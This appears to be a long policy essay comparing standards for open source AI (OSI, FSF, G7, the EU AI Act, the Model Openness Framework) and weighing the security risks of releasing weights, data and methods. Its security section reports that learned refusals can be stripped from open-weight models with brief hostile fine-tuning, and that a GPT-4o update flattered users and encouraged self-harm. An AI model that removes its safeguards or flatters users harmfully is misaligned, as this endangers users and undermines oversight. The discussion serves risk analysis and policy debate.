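The same rules apply when someone releases only part of a system, so weights without the code and data information are not "open source weights". When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had unsuitable licences, or both.

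Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes and allows all of them in an open source system.

| Class of data | What outsiders can do with it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Inspect it while it stays online | Say where it is |
| Obtainable | Get it from a third party, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
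| Unshareable | Nothing, as with patients' records | Describe it in detail |

For the last class, the OSI wants a description detailed enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' data.

Most of the OSI's reasons for not requiring the data are legal. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) says that European copyright law lets developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. Patients may agree to the use of their records for training but not to publication. Copyright also varies by country, and any large dataset will contain some protected work by accident. The OSI thinks a model shouldn't lose its open source status because of this. If open source developers had to publish all their data, they could use only freely shareable data, while closed developers could also use the rest. A participant in the OSI forum thread *Training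 data access* argued that open source developers would lose copyright exceptions that suit software freedom well.

The OSI also argues that training data isn't source code. Programmers change a program by editing its source, but people rarely change a trained model by editing its data and retraining from scratch.

These reasons support different rules. If data isn't part of what people need to modify a model, no developer should have to publish any. If the obstacle is the law, developers should publish whatever the law allows. The OSI has never quite settled which rule it means. Suppose a company pays its staff to write a million example answers for post-training. It owns the answers and could publish them, but the definition seems to ask only for a description, since they are neither public nor on sale. The OSI's FAQ lets developers withhold data they cannot share "for explainable reasons",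 which may or may not include commercial advantage. The OSI's page on open weights says open source developers release the dataset "when legally allowed", but *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), also from the OSI, asks for "either the training data or a detailed account" of how the developer built it. This ambiguity matters because post-training data is the scarcest kind.

### Revisions since 2024

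The OSI has not replaced version 1.0, and Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), posted on 1 December, still links to it as the current definition. The OSI said in 2025 that it would keep developing the definition. In a white paper for the OSI and the think tank Open Future, Tarkowski (2025) proposed moving beyond open data to "data commons". Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026) invited experts to a meeting in North Carolina on 21 October to examine the definition's impact and how to apply it. Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes the series as a discussion of the definition's future.

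The clearest change so far came from governments. On 29 May 2026, digital ministers from the G7 (2026) approved a non-binding "Vision on AI openness" with four labels:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data** has public weights, training code, code for running the model and full training data.
- **Open Source AI** has the same, except that a developer may describe data instead of sharing it where sharing is "legally or technically impossible".
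- **Open Weights AI** has weights and the code to run them, under an open source licence.
- **Weights Available AI** has the same files under a licence that restricts their use.

OSI staff spent three months helping to draft the G7 text, and Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that the text's exception for data is narrower than the OSI's own. Under the G7 wording, the company with a million example answers would have to publish them or accept a lower label. This seems to me the better rule for anyone who accepts the OSI's legal arguments, because it lets developers withhold only the data that those arguments justify withholding.

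### Whether a description is enough to study a model

In Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition of open source AI that allows secret data "makes no sense".

Julia Ferraioli made a more detailed case in the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* while the definition was still in draft. She argued that developers and critics could disagree endlessly about who counts as a skilled person and which systems are substantially equivalent. Naming a source isn't always enough either. Wikipedia changes constantly, so a list of articles is of limited use without the dates the developer copied them. She also didn't think a model was really open if it was trained on Reddit posts that everyone else must pay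 to license.

Ferraioli was answering Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, who had defended the draft earlier in the thread. He wrote that the wording was deliberately vague so that it would outlast changes in technology, but that its purpose was to let people retrain and improve a model. He added that the law treats data differently from code. Even Pythia, among the most open models of the time, had a training set that its developers might be able to distribute in Japan but not in the United States. Ferraioli accepted that the law differs, but thought a definition based on it would be brittle, because laws vary by country and change over time.

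The final text addresses some of Ferraioli's complaints by spelling out what a description must contain. It also explicitly allows paid data, a practice she disliked. The OSI compares such data to a part that someone building open hardware has to buy.

A good description of the training data helps people study a model. For example, it can show that most of the medical text came from one country, which suggests where to look for bias. But it can't show whether a particular exam question or home address was in the data. A September 2026 OSI article promoting open source AI praises a study in which researchers added new facts to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget them. The researchers used the full dataset and the checkpoints, and the OSI's definition doesn't clearly guarantee access to either.

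### Whether people can modify a model without the data

Another participant in the thread asked how anyone could remove Wikipedia's influence from a model without the rest of its training data. Fine-tuning can change a model's output, but getting a model that was never trained on Wikipedia requires retraining on everything else. In *Draft v.0.0.7 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, a critic compared a model without its data to freeware, which people can run for free but can't properly change because they lack the source.

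One reply was that nobody rebuilds OLMo or Pythia just to check the result, and that people instead fine-tune the finished model or train a substantially different one. The OSI says volunteers who analysed existing systems considered the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a model than the data. Outsiders can use that code and the data information to train a new model without the private data.

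The OSI is right about most changes. DeepSeek adapted Alibaba's Qwen without Alibaba's data, and hundreds of research papers rely on similar work. The Wikipedia example is an exception, and the OSI's answer works only when enough of the remaining data is available. If a developer trained mostly on private text, outsiders who follow its recipe will produce a different model rather than a modified version of the original.

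People can study and alter a model without being able to reproduce it exactly, so some critics demand too much. A contributor to *On the current definition of Open Source AI* wanted developers to publish all the data and every random value so that others could rebuild an exact copy, a standard that almost no large release would meet.

### Medical records and the word "free"

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) is stricter than the OSI. In slides for a conference in early 2025, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz say that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. They call the criteria a work in progress. In March 2026 the FSF applied this principle to Anthropic, whose training data apparently included a book whose copyright the FSF holds. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic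 Over Infringed Copyright*, the FSF called on the company to share its complete training inputs with every user.

The OSI replies to demands like these with the case of medicine, where a strict rule would exclude models trained on confidential records. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) quotes the FSF as saying that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical data, and that using the resulting model to diagnose disease could be "ethically excusable". But the FSF would still call the model nonfree. To consider its use just, the FSF would require the software to be free and users to be able to train the model further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

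Both organisations would let a hospital use the model, but they disagree about what to call it. The medical example is therefore a weak argument for calling such models open source, though it is a good argument against banning them. The OSI would also have to argue that developers of useful models deserve the label and would suffer without it.

The FSF's rule would also exclude far more than medical models. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, proposes a similar rule that would treat training data as source code and apply the original definition to it. Ai2 can publish Olmo 3's data on permissive terms, but it can't give away the copyright that writers generally keep in text from the web. Olmo 3 would therefore meet a rule that developers must publish their data, but probably not a rule that every document must carry a free licence. Critics of the OSI often switch between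 these two demands, although the second is much harder to meet.

### Reproducibility and the timing of the definition

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected to the definition's timing as well as its content. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) argues that the public should be able to reproduce the scientific process of building a system. He says the OSI refused to require this because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and that this reasoning gave too much weight to companies that wanted to call models they had already released open source. He also asks why the OSI didn't involve the novelists, painters and musicians whose work ends up in training data.

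The OSI answers that its definition of open source software doesn't require reproducibility either, although it makes reproducibility possible, and that other bodies can add stricter conditions. It says more than 100 people from 27 countries took part in the process. It also had reason to hurry because governments were already writing special provisions for open source AI into law.

Kühn's case is weaker on data than his title suggests. He thinks freely licensed public data is the ideal, but he doesn't know whether it is the only way to respect users' rights, and he expects the answer to take at least a decade. He is more persuasive when he argues that the OSI should have published "recommendations" rather than a definition, because a definition becomes very hard to tighten once companies rely on it. Version 1.0 is unchanged two years later. However, OLMo already had public training data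 in 2024, so at least one model could have met a stricter definition.

### Openwashing and degrees of openness

Both sides say they are fighting "openwashing", marketing a model as open while withholding important parts or restricting its use. The usual example is Meta, which called Llama 2 open source although the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A forum participant made a different complaint about Mistral, that it could put an unrestricted Apache 2.0 licence on its weights and benefit from the label while publishing none of the data or code behind them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that five of the ten most-used open models in a Mozilla report carry an OSI-approved licence, but such a licence doesn't mean that a model meets the OSI's AI definition.

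The OSI's remedy is a definition that a model either meets or fails. One contributor to the forum argued that recognising degrees of openness helps openwashers, who can then claim to be partly open. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that the OSI's definition "did not gain support" and that assessing each component separately is probably the better approach.

The Model Openness Framework, the Linux Foundation scheme that Landay uses, has three cumulative classes, so a Class I release must also include everything required for Classes II and III.

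| Class | What it adds |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, testing and running the model, evaluation data, and supporting software |
| I, Open Science | Training datasets, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints, and a research paper |

The Open Source Initiative based an early draft of its checklist on the paper that introduced this framework, but the final definition doesn't match any one class. Like Class I, it requires the data-processing code, but it doesn't require the checkpoints, and it accepts a description of data that Class I requires in full.

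The Linux Foundation also publishes a licence called OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights. Developers used to borrow software licences for their weights, or use different licences for weights, code and data. OpenMDW covers all three and grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. People who redistribute the material must keep the licence and any notices of origin. They lose their rights if they file a lawsuit claiming that the material infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. The licence puts no conditions on the model's outputs.

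OpenMDW applies only to what a developer chooses to supply, so a developer can use it to release weights alone. It doesn't clear other people's rights in the training data. Users can find out which files they have from the framework's class, and what they may do with them from the licence.

Grades of openness are more informative than a pass-or-fail test for someone choosing a model, because the test puts a developer that publishes trillions of tokens in the same category as one that publishes none if both fail. But a law that gives open models special treatment needs a cut-off.

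### What the EU AI Act exempts

The OSI says its definition matters to legislators because the European Union's AI Act exempts some open source AI from its rules. But the Act sets its own conditions for general-purpose models. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that the developer can't charge for the model, limit it to research or set a cap on users. Neither the Act nor the guidelines require the training data or the training code.

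A developer that qualifies is exempt from only some of the Act's duties. It loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Duty | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
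| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assess risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Does not apply | Applies |

The Act still requires a summary of training content for open models because, as its preamble recognises, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data. Developers use a Commission template to list the main datasets and the web domains from which they took the most text. Larger companies list the top 10% of domains by volume. The summary provides much less than the data information the OSI requires, since nobody could rebuild a similar model from it. It also doesn't list individual works.

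A separate exemption covers complete AI systems released under free and open source licences. It doesn't apply to high-risk uses, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots.

The label therefore has legal value, but that value has little to do with the dispute over data. A developer that publishes its whole dataset gets no larger exemption under these rules than one that publishes only weights and the required information. Publishing the data may still help the developer's customers comply. The OSI notes that companies building on a model may need to check its data for quality, privacy and copyright problems.

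### Three releases under five standards

DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 with weights under the unrestricted MIT licence and a technical paper, but without the training data or complete training code. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models come with weights, training recipes and a large amount of data, and Nvidia committed to releasing all the data it had the right to redistribute. But it issued the first of these models under its own licence, which the OSI has not approved. The first Apertus models came with weights, checkpoints and training code under Apache 2.0, and with scripts that rebuild the pretraining data from public sources. The table's entry for Apertus 1.5 is based on the assumption that it keeps those terms.

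| Standard | DeepSeek-R1 | Nemotron 3 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSI definition | Fails | Fails under Nvidia's licence | Probably passes |
| Model Openness Framework | Class III at most | Class II at most | Class I, if the scripts count as publishing the data |
| G7 labels | Open Weights AI | Depends on the licence | Open Source AI, perhaps with Open Data |
| EU exemption for models | Probably qualifies | Depends on the licence and training compute | Probably qualifies |
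| FSF's proposed criteria | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |

DeepSeek-R1 does well under the European rules but badly under the OSI's. Its training compute appears to be about a third of the European threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter per training token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

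Nemotron 3 gives outsiders far more to study than DeepSeek-R1, but its licence could leave it with a lower G7 label. If Nvidia released the same files under Apache 2.0 and fully described the missing data, Nemotron 3 could pass the OSI's test and earn the G7's "Open Source AI" label. It would still not qualify for Class I, which makes no exception for data that a developer can't legally share.

Apertus comes closest to satisfying everyone, but its scripts work only while the original sources stay online. If a large source disappears, outsiders will no longer be able to obtain its data, though they will still have an accurate description of it. The FSF would probably object even if every source stayed online, because much of the text comes from web pages without a free licence.

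## The case for withholding some ingredients

Most standards of openness rank a developer higher the more it publishes. Security researchers object that some ingredients can help people do serious harm and can't be withdrawn once published. Few of these researchers want everything kept secret. Their argument is most developed for the weights of very capable models, and only parts of it apply to data, code and process knowledge.

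### Why weights worry security researchers

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can fix it for every customer at once. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. That model had over 3 million monthly downloads when the paper was written, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written for governments, adds that hosting sites can delete a dangerous model. Deletion stops casual users, but not people who already have a copy.

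Downloaders can also remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and anyone who runs the model privately can leave them out. Others are refusals that the model learned in post-training, which further training can undo. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues report that even the best of these defences fail after a few hundred steps of hostile training when other researchers attack them. Even if a defence held for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove it. People already share thousands of text models with their safeguards removed, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

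In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, partly because of biological risks. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas defending against one takes years even in the best case. He presents this as a question to test before release, not as an established fact.

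OpenAI has also warned Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), though an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". The company wants open models to fit within a national framework, which it has not described. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect regulatory capture, in which safety rules would protect the largest companies from competitors. But the technical claims also have support outside the two companies. Most of Casper's co-authors work at universities, non-profits or the UK's AI Security Institute, and one works at Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

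Ai2 and other fully open developers publish their weights anyway, so they have already accepted these risks. They still need to know how much more risk they add by publishing everything else.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to answer such questions. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that a release creates beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already pose. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little if Wikipedia explains it equally well. Their test has six steps:

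1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the harm worse despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the test on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Image editors had existed for decades, but open models run on an ordinary laptop and let people without any skill make such images of a specific person. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped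 or only partly completed some of the test's steps. Those six studies may still be right, but none is enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk.

Stefano Maffulli of the OSI and staff from EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta were among the authors, so advocates of open models were well represented. Four authors also worked on Casper's paper, which is some evidence that the test also appeals to people worried about open weights.

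The results go out of date quickly. The conclusion about software flaws rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That was reasonable in February 2024, but much less so after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The baseline has also risen. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, another open-weight model of similar ability added less risk than it would have a month earlier.

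Bengio and colleagues point out that when the baseline rises with each release, every release can look acceptable compared with the one before while the total risk climbs. Hypothetically, if ten releases each raised the chance of some harm by 5% over the previous level, together they would raise it by 63%. A regulator would therefore need a fixed baseline as well as a moving one. The test also leaves out the benefits of a release, so it isn't enough to decide whether to publish, and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of.

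Kapoor and colleagues applied their test only to weights. The table extends it to the other three ingredients.

| Ingredient | What is already public | What another release could add | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web archives and datasets of several trillion tokens | Private records, illegal images or links to them, hazardous text in one place | Anyone |
| Software stack | Complete training programs, including Ai2's | Cheaper training at very large scale | Groups with large computing clusters |
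| Process knowledge | Recipes for models some months behind the best | Unpublished methods that reduce costs or strengthen existing models | Mostly rich laboratories, but small teams for some methods |

### Risks in the training data

Much training text comes from public web pages, and copying most of them into a dataset adds little danger. The exceptions are pages that have since disappeared and facts that were hard to find. If a website deletes somebody's home address, the address remains in every copy of a dataset that included the page. Anyone with a copy can find that person with a text search, without using AI.

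Hazardous text is a harder problem because filtering it out can create a new risk. A developer may remove documents about, say, biological weapons before pretraining to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The removed documents then form a sorted collection of hazardous material. Publishing only the text that passed the filter adds little risk, but publishing everything with the filter's labels could save an attacker a lot of searching. Post-training data can have the same problem, since examples for safety training may include the harmful answers that a model should learn to avoid.

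A collection of the documents rejected from the training data would be more useful to someone who also had the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a model trained without text on biological threats that could still answer questions about them when researchers put a textbook or scientific paper in its input. They also say it is unclear how much finding suitable data slows people who want to retrain a model for harm. If it slows them substantially, the rejected documents are worth guarding even though most of them came from the public web.

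### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented case of harmful training data involves images. LAION, a non-profit, published LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion links to online pictures with captions. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, distributed no pictures itself, and ran filters for illegal content before the release.

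The filters missed some abuse images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Tech Policy Press that an outsider had spotted what looked like abuse material in the dataset, could not get anyone to act, and came to his team. From about September 2023, the team submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so nobody had to look at the pictures. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media. The true number was probably higher, because PhotoDNA matches only images that child protection groups already know about.

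Supporters of secrecy can point to the open distribution of LAION's index of image links. Developers who downloaded the linked images obtained illegal ones, often without knowing it, and trained models on them. LAION took the index down as soon as it learned of the findings, but this did not affect existing copies or finished models. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop distributing when no central authority hosts the data.

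Supporters of openness can reply that outsiders discovered the problem only because they could search the index. Fortune (2023) reports that anti-abuse researchers had thought some image generators produced abusive pictures only by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. The discovery corrected that mistake, which public access to Stable Diffusion's weights had not done.

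The repair relied on openness too. LAION (2024) published a new version in August, checked with the Stanford team and two child protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones, though many of them were probably dead by then. According to The Decoder, anyone with a dataset derived from the original can compare it with the new index and delete the entries LAION removed.

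Amazon, which keeps its training data closed, reported in 2025 that it had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items of child sexual abuse material in data gathered for training, and it removed them before training its models. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that, according to child safety officials, Amazon gave no information about where the items came from, which may have kept police from finding perpetrators and victims. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned the national reporting centre in 2024 that its reports would lack the detail needed for action. Amazon protected its models better than LAION protected its users, but its reports left investigators with very little to follow up, whereas they had the links for LAION-5B.

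None of this shows that LAION should have kept its index private. The confirmed images were already in fingerprint databases, so a thorough check before release would have caught many of them, and the Stanford team recommends such checks for future datasets. A child protection group could run the same check on a closed dataset if the company allowed it. The method doesn't work for most other harmful data, because there is no fingerprint database of private addresses or of passages that would help someone make a pathogen. For these, developers have to rely on classifiers, which miss some harmful data and flag some that is harmless.

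### Code, methods and the ability to build models

Training code on its own adds the least risk. People who want to train a model without safeguards can already download complete training programs, but they lack the computing power. Code becomes sensitive mainly when it contains an unpublished method, and then the method is what needs protection.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives the fullest recent account of why such methods might need protecting. Drawing on 20 experts in AI and security, it argues that stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Anyone who had learned the technique before its publication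 could have made all their later models far more usable.

Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. That could let groups with fewer chips, and perhaps no interest in safeguards, build models they otherwise couldn't. They would still need enough chips, data and engineers to use those methods. A criminal gang couldn't do much with a recipe for a frontier pretraining run, though it might sell the recipe to a government that could use it.

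Post-training methods are different because they are often cheap and work on models that are already public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that these methods deserve particular attention, along with techniques for getting more out of a finished model, because a small team could use them to strengthen someone else's base model. This complicates the case for full release. Open recipes and data are scarcest for post-training, so publishing them would help honest researchers most, but it might also help the largest number of people who would misuse them.

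Amodei's statement suggests another reason to guard methods. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he says this danger is the same whether or not anyone releases the weights. A government with its own laboratories would have more use for a better training method than for weights. Yet none of his three proposals (chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing) would restrict the publication of research.

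Situational Awareness, an essay on security at American laboratories, argues for secrecy by comparing AI with nuclear physics in 1939, when Edward Teller and others urged colleagues to continue research on fission but stop publishing results, which they feared the Nazis would use. The comparison works best for a discovery that few people know about and that rivals are unlikely to make soon. Many AI methods fail one of those conditions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation, and that others lose their value within weeks because somebody else finds them.

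Another essay, *How useful is the information you get*, considers what people learn from working inside AI companies. It observes that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. This suggests that secret methods give their owners a fairly short lead. The essay also argues that safety researchers lose little by not knowing these methods, because most of what is understood about misaligned models doesn't depend on the details of training. If both points hold, keeping frontier training methods secret does modest good and modest harm. The second point is weaker for a researcher tracing a fault in one particular model.

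The recipes that fully open developers publish today seem to add little risk. Ai2's models trail the best, so the leading laboratories presumably know most of what is in its reports, and a hostile government could find much of the rest in other papers. Universities and smaller companies gain the most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether it is better for methods in general to spread, and say that the answer may change as AI systems become more capable.

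### Staged release

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* rejects that choice for advanced open-weight models. The most familiar proposal is staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups and watches for problems. The developer might start with invited testers, then sell access over the internet, then let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and finally publish the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using the fine-tuning stage to watch for problems would not normally want to restrict what customers train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still cancel the release.

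Developers don't appear to do much of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for the most downloaded open-weight model family from each of ten leading organisations in 2025. None of the documents mentioned staged release, and only those for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported testing the model after hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high-risk ability. The other developers may have taken precautions without writing about them, but outsiders can't tell.

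A developer can also release most of a model and keep a few layers of it on its own servers. Users then need access to those servers to run the model, so the developer can still cut them off. However, constant communication with the servers slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

Staged release helps only until the final stage, when the weights are published and can't be recalled. A rival may also publish an equally capable model during the wait. Krikorian argues that most developers of leading open-weight models are outside the US government's reach anyway, and that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. These are good reasons to doubt that one company's delay prevents misuse for long, but they are weaker objections to a short delay that defenders use well, for example by running the new model on their own software and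 fixing the flaws it finds.

### Selective release

A developer could instead publish its safety methods, test results and filtered training data, and hold back its newest training methods for a fixed period. Casper and colleagues support the publishing part of this approach, calling for openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Bengio and colleagues also see benefits in sharing data, code and evaluation tools, which help others understand and adapt a model.

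Separating safety methods from the rest is difficult, however. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both better behaved and much more useful, so a laboratory could have classed it either way. Companies have a commercial reason to call such a method dangerous and withhold it.

Publishing filtered data also doesn't prove that the developer trained only on that data. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show it had excluded certain material without revealing the dataset. These proofs currently need far too much computing power for training runs with trillions of tokens, so confidential audits are the practical option.

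Announcing a publication date in advance would partly answer the objection about commercial motives, because everyone could see whether the company kept to it. The right delay would vary, since some methods lose their value in weeks and others keep it for years. Until that date, researchers would have to study somewhat older models. Private records and illegal images need a different rule, because they do not become safer to publish with age.

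## What training data reveals that weights do not

In 2025 many researchers studying how models learn to reason experimented on Qwen, which has public weights but private training data. Some of the improvements they reported probably had little to do with reasoning. This is a well-documented case of closed data misleading a field, though it also shows how much people can work out from weights alone.

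### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics scores

Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally rewards right answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how bad the reward could get before training stopped helping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with each of five rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| What the program rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
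|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones, even though random rewards carry no information about mathematics. But random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes lowered their scores.

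Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it can't run it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with bad rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to about 90%. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, they trace the effect to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change the probability of a token. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that already has a probability of 0.85 when the limit is 20%. The ceiling is then 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule never stops the token from becoming more likely, but it does act when the token becomes much less likely. As a result, random rewards on balance strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

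Wu and colleagues think Qwen already tended to recall the answers. When shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test from May 2025, after Qwen's release, neither model completed any of the problems. This is strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

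The evidence that contamination explains the gains from random rewards is weaker. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement. But long random calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, so a behavior that helps with one may not help with the other. The team also found that much of the apparent gain came from an artificially low starting score. Qwen's base model did badly on questions in the official chat format, and training raised its score partly by adapting it to that format.

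Other researchers doubt that contamination fully explains why spurious rewards help. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that these rewards can help even on uncontaminated tests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training OLMo 2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. Results differed sharply between prompts with and without an added instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama showed the same pattern. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

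Researchers have been arguing about this since the summer of 2025 without access to Qwen's training data, which would do much to settle it. They could search the data for all 500 problems and check whether random rewards raised scores only on the problems that appear there.

### Why the error spread

Qwen was popular because anyone could download it and it was strong at mathematics. Shao and colleagues cite ten papers whose conclusions came from experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They retested two of the published methods, one that trains a model on its own majority-vote answers and one that trains it on a single example. Both methods improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, neither helped Llama or OLMo.

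A rise in a team's scores could mean that its method worked or that the model had already seen the test. Nobody outside Alibaba could search the training data to check. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledged possible contamination because the training and validation sets of MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, are so similar. But that acknowledgement doesn't identify which questions researchers should discard.

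Careless measurement contributed to the problem along with closed data. Running the same experiment on Llama or OLMo would have exposed the problem, and that requires only weights. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a team that tried to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning and found no improvement, because the papers had understated how well the models did beforehand. With better habits, researchers would have caught much of this without any release from Alibaba.

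Lambert and some of his co-authors on *Spurious Rewards* worked at Ai2, which wants researchers to use Olmo. That is a reason to check their advice about Qwen, but Wu and most of his co-authors were at Fudan University and also concluded that researchers should test several model families.

### Paraphrased test questions in Olmo 3's data

Publishing training data lets outsiders find problems the developer missed. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data for questions from four well-known tests. At least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. Ai2 had reported Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic and had run its own contamination checks. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

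The team, led by Arb Research, was mainly looking for paraphrases, which ordinary checks miss because they compare strings of words. A program converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. For two programming tests, MBPP and CodeForces, an AI model then checked the closest matches. It counted a pair as duplicates if learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs.

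Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Ai2's own method for removing test questions would have caught only 5.83% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs.

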